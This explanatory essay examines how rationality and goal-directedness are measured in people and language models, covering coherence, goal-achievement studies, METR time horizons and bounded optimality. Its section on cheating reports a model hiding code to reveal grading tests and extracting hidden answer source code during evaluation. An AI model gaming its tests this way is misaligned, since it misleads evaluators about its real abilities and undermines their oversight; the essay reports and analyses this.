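At a 30% chance of rain, the garden is the better choice, but it sometimes turns out worse than the hall. Over ten such weddings, an adviser that always picks the garden has a 15% chance of a lower total than one that always picks the hall. Over a hundred weddings, the chance falls to about 1%. A single wet wedding is therefore very weak evidence of a bad choice. Similarly, a dry wedding doesn't show that an adviser was right to keep the party in the garden at a 70% chance of rain.

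Ability is harder to separate from effectiveness. A weak chess player may lose nearly every game while choosing as well as it can. A commenter on the online essay *What do people mean when they say that something will become more* suggests describing such a player as trying to win, with a rating of 1950. Limitations like this rating or a doctor's incomplete knowledge don't make anyone irrational. But the same commenter calls some Go programs irrational because they play at a superhuman level but mishandle one kind of cyclic pattern. That could equally be a gap in their ability. Distinguishing irrationality from a lack of ability requires evidence that the agent could have done better.

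### Fixing the goal independently

Suppose the adviser keeps weddings in the garden whenever rain is more than 70% likely. This seems a poor way to keep guests dry, but the adviser perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to a garden wedding at those odds and 0 to anything else. Any behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind. The essay gives the example of the chess programs Deep Blue and Stockfish, which would be equally rational if each program's utility function were just a table of the moves it makes. The claim that an agent achieves its goals is therefore uninformative unless the goal is defined independently of what the agent does.

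Money pumps don't solve this problem. A person who prefers red apples in odd-numbered hours and green ones in even-numbered hours will pay a trader for a swap every hour, but this is a loss only if the person cares about the money and has no real preference that depends on the time. Another reader points out that commuters pay to travel to work in the morning and back in the evening, and nobody considers this exploitation.

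One proposed fix is to prefer simple utility functions. "Win at chess" is much shorter than a table of every move Stockfish would make, and it predicts the moves well. This is a sensible way to guess an agent's goal, but simplicity is a bad measure of rationality. Someone who collects coins for their total value is no more or less rational than someone who collects them for their total size, even if one aim is easier to describe. If simplicity measured rationality, a machine that wanted only paperclips would be more rational than one that wanted paperclips and living people.

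The essay itself favours counting only preferences that stay the same over time and when the situation changes slightly. This excludes the apple buyer, and an adviser whose choice of venue flips when the user adds a comma. Arguments that competition will push AI towards coherence need some such restriction too, because without one competition would have no behaviour to eliminate.

Another repair is to call an agent irrational only if its wants conflict, and merely incompetent if its actions fail to serve them. This distinction is useful, but it assumes we already know what the agent wants. It would also count an agent as merely incompetent when it knows the necessary means to its end, could take it, and doesn't, which is the clearest case of instrumental irrationality.

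The most practical fix is to take the goal from what people say they want, or from the instructions they give a machine. A player who says she wants to win a tournament and gets drunk that morning has failed by her stated goal. With a language model, researchers can write the goal into the prompt and score the model against it. But an agent may have other aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a man who wants health above all but, out of habit, intends to smoke and lights up. He achieves what he intends but not what he values most. A language model may also have acquired aims in training that are not in the prompt.

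### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate effort from ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. To measure it, they test a model on each subtask separately, predict how well it could do on the whole task, and compare that with how well it actually does.

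Their environment, Blocksworld, is a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. The model types commands to pick up, stack and measure blocks. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the model can take any number of measurements. If two blocks are 9 and 8 cm tall, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about 20% of the time. If it averages nine measurements of each, the error rate falls below 1%.

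There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: find the two tallest blocks and build a tower from them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: choose the two towers and build them, with a 20% chance that an action turns into a random one and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the work.
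- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

For the first task, the only subtask is estimating a block's height. The prediction then works as follows:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks.
2. Add to each an error drawn from those the model made when estimating a height was its whole job.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.
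4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

The other tasks also need the model to list possible arrangements, judge them, select the best one and build it, so Everitt and colleagues tested these abilities separately and simulated them in the same way. The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. With four blocks, for example, a random pair might average 15 cm in height, and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors would limit it to 16.8 cm, and it averages 16.35 cm. It has gained 1.35 cm over chance out of a possible 1.8 cm, so it scores 1.35 / 1.8 = 0.75. Like the weak chess player who chooses as well as it can, a less capable model that could reach only 16 cm, and did, would score 1 even though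 its towers are shorter.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. On the tasks that required measuring, it was unclear from the data whether these two fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have.

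More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait.

Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below its predicted level. Long conversations can also make a model worse at everything, so they had the Gemini models work through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation of similar length. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so conversation length cannot fully explain the shortfall.

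The method assumes that a model knows how to combine the subtasks. The transcripts mostly support this, though on three of the tasks all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A bigger difficulty is that a model may score low because it is pursuing some other goal. If training has taught it to finish quickly, measuring each block once may serve that goal well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the way people and animals save energy. Their scores measure how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt, not whether it pursues some goal efficiently.

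The study's method is more useful today than its scores. The eight models it tested are now well behind the frontier, and it left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses.

### Means that have stopped being useful

A rational agent should value a subgoal only as long as it leads to the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved one step at a time through a grid of squares and walls towards a goal square, and could see the whole map. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

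In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The model nearly always reached the goal, so measuring only success would have missed these detours.

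In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. With about 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

This may be because keys in stories and games are usually worth having. A model that has learnt this from text may go towards a key without checking whether it needs one. An agent that treats a means as an end can be very good at tasks with the usual structure but still waste effort when the structure changes.

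Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the network for the cause of its mistakes. They trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity and recovered a rough map, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some moves that look like weak pursuit of the goal may therefore be sensible moves by an agent that is wrong about where the goal is. Everitt and colleagues' method uses only behaviour, so it can detect such a false belief only if one of the subtasks happens to test it.

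### Knowing the right action and taking another

In one transcript from Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a simple gambling task. The model has 50 turns to press buttons. Each button has a different average payout, which the model can learn only by pressing it. A standard method is to score each button by adding a bonus to its average payout so far, with a larger bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried, and press the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them.

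The model's reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it came close to the standard method's results, so its main weakness was failing to explore. Training smaller versions of Gemma on the game's rewards made them explore more and narrowed the gap.

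Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the model's reasoning was correct, it pressed the right button 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from random pressing. A version trained to read scientific papers more efficiently reached 50.3%.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still lists the gap as a known problem but describes it slightly differently. A model can write a correct algorithm for a problem and then fail to carry it out. Running the algorithm as a program avoids this. This seems to be a failure of ability, since a long calculation is harder to perform than to describe. Gemma's failure looks more like irrationality, because the model had already done the calculation when it chose another button.

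Newer models also show a gap in medicine, though a much smaller one. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment and counted cases where a model had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. The rate ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Gemini committed more readily and was often wrong, so its lower rate was not a sign of better judgement. When a wrong treatment does far more harm than a referral to a colleague, declining to choose may be rational.

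A model's description of its own character predicts its actions less well than its reasoning about a particular choice does. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast overstated its altruism by 33 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet understated its own by 5. The overstatement may come from training that rewards kind words, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the models have a goal they fail to pursue.

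### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measure of goal achievement is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task and recorded how long they took. It then gives each model six attempts at each task and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the time humans need. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

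The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task might take a freelancer two hours and a regular employee less.

At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its results therefore depended more on which task it got than on variation between attempts at the same task, though that variation, from which researchers calculate error-incoherence, also mattered. Trying again would help only with the mixed third. If GPT-5 had a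 50% chance on each of those, three attempts at every task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, compared with 88% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

The 80% horizon is much shorter (about 25 minutes for GPT-5), partly because long tasks have more subgoals and failing at one can mean failing the whole task. An agent with a 93% chance of completing each step will complete ten steps in a row about half the time, but only three in a row about 80% of the time. By this reasoning, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured horizon is even shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty and a model fails at some short ones every time.

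Horizons have grown very quickly. The first five values here come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from METR:

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
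| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here because in January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The recent values are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are no longer hard enough for the models. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, which, as Lee explains, makes it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The results also depend more on the method of analysis when models fail fewer tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

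Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that these systems' main weakness is unreliability. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. A model that succeeds half the time may serve a programmer who can test code and discard what fails, but it won't serve a couple planning a wedding, who can't redo it. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

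Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal itself may be unclear or change along the way. METR accepts much of this, and found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on AI's work inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This counts against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements, which describe a different kind of task.

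METR has since moved towards harder and less tidy tasks. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research contest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect these results if training works best where a computer can check whether the model has reached the goal.

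### Whose goal counts when a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

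Sol's time horizon depends enormously on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks.

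The three figures come from the same behaviour. A run that extracts the answer fails if the goal is working software, but succeeds efficiently if the goal is the highest possible mark from an automatic grader. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which dumps dirt on the floor to collect it again, is rational in the same sense.

On a task with no exploitable flaw, both goals lead to the same actions, so even a perfect record on such tasks would not show which goal a model pursues. Sol's cheating on flawed tasks is evidence that it pursued the score, at least on those tasks. But METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon from the same network.

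Under its standard rule, METR sensibly judges success by the goal of the person who sets the task. But when Sol cheated, METR did not learn whether Sol could have solved the task honestly. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore be a fair estimate of how much honest work Sol would do under those instructions, but an underestimate of how much it could do.

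## How the standards conflict, and what limited computation changes

An agent can meet one of the standards described so far and fail another. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, has coherent beliefs. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) points out that South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and failed to provide timely treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the figures add up to 100.9%, but would have provided treatment.

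Preferences can also be incoherent without leading to a bad result. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes a car buyer who chooses the cheaper of two cars unless their prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case the buyer chooses the safer one. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper. This cycle does no harm if the buyer finds only two of the cars for sale, buys one and keeps it.

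| Case | Standard met | Standard failed |
|---|---|---|
| A minister who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does | Belief coherence | Accuracy |
| The forecaster whose chances of rain and of a dry day are each calibrated but add up to 120% or 80% | Calibration | Belief coherence |
| The car buyer, if no dealer keeps offering swaps for a fee | Goal achievement | Preference coherence |
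| An adviser that predicts Saturday's weather correctly, but only after the hall has stopped taking bookings | Accuracy | Goal achievement |

In practice, an agent that does well on one standard may still tend to do well on the others. Perfect accuracy logically guarantees coherence, because a perfectly accurate agent has a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and those credences are coherent.

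### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists have argued for decades about which standard of rationality to apply to people. Kenneth Hammond divided the standards into coherence criteria and correspondence criteria. According to Dunwoody's *Introduction to the special issue* (2009), coherence criteria compare judgements with logic or another formal model, while correspondence criteria compare them with what happens in the world.

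The choice of standard affects how rational people look. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that, for suitably chosen descriptions, most people think "A and B" more probable than A alone. They counted this as an error because it breaks a law of probability. Psychologists in the tradition of Egon Brunswik, who studied how people judge their surroundings from unreliable cues, mostly ask whether judgements turn out right. Some professionals, such as weather forecasters, do very well by that criterion. Hammond wanted the field to treat both kinds of criterion as equals.

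Arkes and colleagues reject coherence as a general standard. They argue that incoherence should harm people if it is a serious fault, and they found little evidence that it does. Their search for studies of money pumps found 107 articles, none of which showed a real person repeatedly losing money because of cyclic preferences.

They also looked at preference reversals. A person may choose a lottery ticket with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet price the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second ticket for $5, swap it for the first, and buy the first back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on the subject, only four tested whether reversals cost people money. In one of these experiments, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds of such trades. In another, a group that could trade without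 limit went from 55 reversals to one after three trades.

These experiments support the defenders of coherence at least as much as the critics. Participants became more coherent when incoherence cost them money, as one would expect from the money pump argument. But the results suggest that such losses rarely last, because people notice a bad trade and stop. A language model with no memory of earlier conversations could accept the same bad trade in each new one. Arkes and colleagues also concede that the lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show it is harmless, since many researchers assumed the harm and never looked for it.

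The evidence on beliefs is mixed. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, to estimate probabilities about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. They then checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

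That evidence covers one topic and one unusual group. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, tested how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on the test forecast more accurately, and their scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, found that superforecasters matched or beat ordinary forecasters and students on tests of coherence. They report that most earlier studies had found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, but that giving more weight to coherent people's forecasts had improved group forecasts by more than 30%.

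A similar result holds for preferences. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) measured how closely people's choices fitted some utility function. People whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had, on average, 15 to 19% more household wealth.

These are the best replies to Arkes and colleagues, but they rest on correlations. Ho and colleagues' test measures whether people can use the rules of probability, and people who can may also know more about the world. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve. So coherence is a useful sign of careful thinking, especially while nobody can check the forecasts, but there is little evidence that making poor judgements more coherent helps.

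### Incoherent choices that work

Arkes and colleagues go further, claiming that the best way to reach a goal can itself produce a cycle. Their example comes from the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer. An animal in winter burns one unit of energy per time step, can store up to 40, and starves if it runs out. It can look for food at three sites, with a 50% chance of finding two units at A, 55% at B and 75% at C. A has no predators, but each visit to B or C carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. With reserves between 15 and 38, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

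The animal's later options explain this apparent paradox. If A and C are available, it can feed safely at A, because it can always go to C when its reserves run low. An animal that starts with 15 units and feeds only at C has about one chance in 14 million of starving before its reserves are full, compared with about 5% at B. An animal that has only A and B must therefore start building up its reserves much earlier.

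A defender of transitivity can answer that the animal never ranks the same three options in a circle, because "A with C to fall back on" is a different option from "A with B to fall back on". The same answer works for the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. This breaks the rule that adding an option shouldn't reverse a choice between two others, but only if taking the last apple is the same act as taking one of two.

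This answer saves the axioms, but if observers can redescribe the options whenever choices look inconsistent, any behaviour will count as consistent, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. Sen and Arkes and colleagues are right that nobody can tell whether an agent's choices are consistent without knowing what it cares about.

The car buyer's cycle is harder to explain away. A buyer who always took the cheapest car would avoid cycles, but would sometimes give up three stars of safety to save $50. Ignoring small price differences generally leads to better choices but makes cycles possible. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that agents with limited abilities often face this kind of trade-off. An agent that uses different methods for different kinds of problem faces it too, because methods that each work well on the problems they suit may still give conflicting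 answers.

A buyer who gave every car a total score for price and safety might choose just as well and would have no cycles in their preferences, because total scores always form a single ranking. But this buyer would have to decide how much each feature is worth and look up the price and safety of every car. The trade-off arises because the buyer's time and attention are limited.

### Why no machine can meet the ideal

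Even a fast computer cannot be fully coherent. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 beliefs in all. Comparing all 4,498,500 pairs at one second each would take 156 eight-hour days (the paper gives more than six years, which doesn't follow from its figures). A computer could check every pair in moments. But three beliefs can conflict even if any two of them are compatible, so checking pairs is not enough. The number of groups doubles with each belief added, and thirty beliefs form more than a billion groups.

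Full coherence also requires certainty about every logical and mathematical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Mathematics already determines whether the digit of π at position 10^100 is a 7, so a coherent agent must give that claim a credence of 0 or 1. For anyone who can't calculate the digit, 10% is much more sensible. Faster computation would not remove the problem entirely. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether it is a logical truth.

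Updating by Bayes' rule is also too hard to compute in general. A full set of credences about 300 yes-or-no facts needs a probability for each of 2^300 combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Programmers reduce the number of probabilities with Bayesian networks, diagrams that record only which facts depend directly on which others. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in these networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of puzzles and scheduling problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

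The proof turns a logic puzzle into a question about probability. Suppose a couple's guest list has to satisfy many conditions, such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "don't invite both Bob and Carol". In the corresponding network, a fair coin toss determines whether each person is invited, and a final node is true if every condition holds. The probability that the final node is true is above zero exactly when some guest list satisfies all the conditions. Anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard. Both results concern the worst cases, and the probabilities in many useful networks are easy to calculate.

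The most ambitious ideal is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. It treats its surroundings as the output of an unknown program and works as follows:

1. It gives every possible program some credence, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.
2. It discards the programs that contradict its observations.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs that remain.

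No computer can run AIXI, because some programs compute forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all. This is the halting problem, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite as a barrier to perfect rationality. Hutter's computable version tries only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but its own computation time doubles with every bit added to the length limit.

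### Standards for limited agents

Philosophers disagree about whether cognitive limits matter to what rationality is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories that dismiss these limits as irrelevant to how one ought to reason from theories that take them into account. A designer can still use an unreachable ideal to evaluate a system, but can't work out from it what a given machine should compute.

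In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, proposed that people satisfice, which means they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Suppose a couple visit halls whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and we subtract 2 points for the time and trouble of each visit. If they take the first hall that scores at least 80, they need five visits on average and end up with a hall that scores 90 on average, or 80 after subtracting for the visits. If they visit 30 halls and take the best, it scores about 97 on average, but subtracting 60 points for the visits leaves about 37. An aspiration level of 80 is the best possible here, because a couple who already have a hall that scores 80 would gain 2 points on average from one more visit, which equals the 2 points subtracted for it.

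Simon did not develop a general recipe for designing limited agents. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), looked for one, and distinguished four notions of rationality:

- Perfect rationality: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its information. This leaves no time for thinking.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.
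- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent picks the best combination of calculations and action. But working out which calculations are worthwhile also takes time, and is often harder than the decision itself.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best given its machine's limited time and memory.

In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l in L_M

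M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. V is the expected value of the outcome when M runs program l in those environments. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would have a low V because it would run out of time and lose.

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be best. Russell (2017) says in *Defining Intelligence* that this is why he wanted a definition with a guaranteed solution.

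### When a rule of thumb beats the exact answer

Suppose the wedding adviser must plan a minibus route to collect guests from their homes, and the driver can't leave until the plan is ready. An exact method checks every order of stops, at a million orders per second. A simple heuristic always sends the minibus to the nearest remaining guest, and takes almost no time to compute. Say the best route takes 60 minutes to drive and the heuristic's takes 75.

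With 12 guests there are 479 million possible orders, so the exact method takes 8 minutes. The bus arrives after 68 minutes, 7 minutes sooner than with the heuristic. With 13 guests there are 6.2 billion orders, and the calculation takes 104 minutes. The bus arrives after 164 minutes, almost an hour and a half later than with the heuristic.

If these were the only two methods, the bounded-optimal program would count the guests, then use the exact method for up to 12 and the heuristic for more. A computer a thousand times faster would raise that limit only to 14. Better exact methods can handle more guests, but the worst-case running time of every known one still grows exponentially.

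Russell and Subramanian built provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines. Their example is a mail sorter that runs several procedures for reading an address, one after another. When the next letter is about to arrive, the sorter acts on the result of the best procedure that has finished. Russell and Subramanian show how to choose the sequence of procedures that gives the highest expected value.

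For more complex machines, finding the best program may be far harder than running it. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on hard enough problems, it would do as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. Both standards depend on the assumed environments, so a program optimal for the expected conditions may do very badly in others.

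Bounded optimality also doesn't require coherence. If the program with the highest expected value on a given machine has cyclic preferences, that program is bounded-optimal. So predicting that AI will make the best use of its hardware is different from predicting that its beliefs and preferences will fit together.

### Biases as good use of limited thinking

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) use the term computational rationality for choosing the option with the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and other resources that computation uses. Psychologists apply the same idea to people, often calling it resource-rational analysis. They ask whether someone who shows an apparent bias is doing as well as they could with a limited amount of thinking.

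The pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths found in language models' probabilities could be such a bias. Suppose an agent judges the chance of rain by imagining eight days, and starts by treating every chance of rain as equally likely. If k of the imagined days are wet, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of (k + 1)/10. On average, this moves the answer a fifth of the way from the true chance towards 50%, which is enough to make related answers incoherent.

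The adjustment still makes the answers more accurate. If the true chance of rain is 40%, the average squared error of the estimate is about 0.020, compared with 0.030 for the raw share k/8. An agent that could imagine a thousand days would get almost the same answer with or without the adjustment, and the incoherence would nearly vanish. A researcher who is free to assume how much effort thinking takes can make almost any mistake look optimal, so this kind of explanation is convincing only if someone has measured that effort independently.

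### Logical induction

An agent that can't be coherent now might become coherent as it works out the consequences of what it knows. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute formalized this idea in a theory called logical induction. They treat an agent's credence in a mathematical statement as the daily market price of a ticket that pays 1.00 if the statement is true. Each day a separate program proves more statements, and traders can buy and sell tickets at the current prices.

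An agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. This is more lenient than the Dutch book standard, under which even one sure loss is a fault, because a logical inductor can still lose a limited amount of money to such a trader.

If the agent kept pricing both a claim and its negation at 0.60, a trader could repeat the same Dutch book and make unlimited profits. A logical inductor's prices for a claim and its negation must therefore approach a total of 1, and in the long run all its prices obey the laws of probability. It can also give sensible prices to claims it can't yet prove or disprove. For digits of π that are too far out to calculate, its price for "this digit is a 7" will settle near 0.10 if no quick method can predict them better.

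Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets their criterion. It simulates a growing list of traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined bets cannot make a significant profit. A computable agent can therefore approach coherence without being logically omniscient. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantee applies only in the long run. On any particular day the prices may be badly inconsistent, and the theory sets no practical limit on how long that can last.

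## Whether language models are rational or imitate rational people

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so even a model that met every standard described so far might only be imitating rational people. Suppose the wedding adviser tells a couple to stay in the garden because the chance of rain is 30%. Someone who calls this mere imitation could be making any of three claims:

- The adviser has no beliefs. It produced the characters "30%", but nothing behind them could be consistent or inconsistent. To test this, we need an account of what a belief is, and then have to look for one in the network's internal activity or in the pattern of its answers.
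- The adviser has beliefs, but it copies its good reasoning from people, and the copy breaks down when the situation changes. The relevant evidence is how it handles problems unlike those in its training text, and whether irrelevant changes, such as a ruder user, make it reason worse.
- The adviser is right for the wrong reasons. It may have chosen the garden because the couple sounded keen on it, and mentioned the forecast only to justify the choice. We can test this by changing the forecast or the couple's tone and seeing which one changes the advice.

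### Whether the norms of coherence apply

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the standards of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues ask about a kind of rationality that requires internal states, such as beliefs, that represent the world and explain the system's behaviour. This is more demanding than the sense in which any machine is rational if it does what it is supposed to do.

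One quick argument for beliefs is that language models know many facts, and whoever knows something also believes it. Hofweber and colleagues reject this. We can learn facts from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed by, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Their own argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The norms of coherence apply to beliefs, and merely carrying information doesn't make a state a belief.
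2. A belief has truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has.
3. The purpose of a network's training determines the standard of correctness for its internal states.
4. The purpose of pretraining is to predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, a network that used it would be working as it should.
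5. A model with only ordinary pretraining therefore has no beliefs and is arational.
6. Training for truthfulness can make truth part of the standard, and the model's internal states can then be beliefs.
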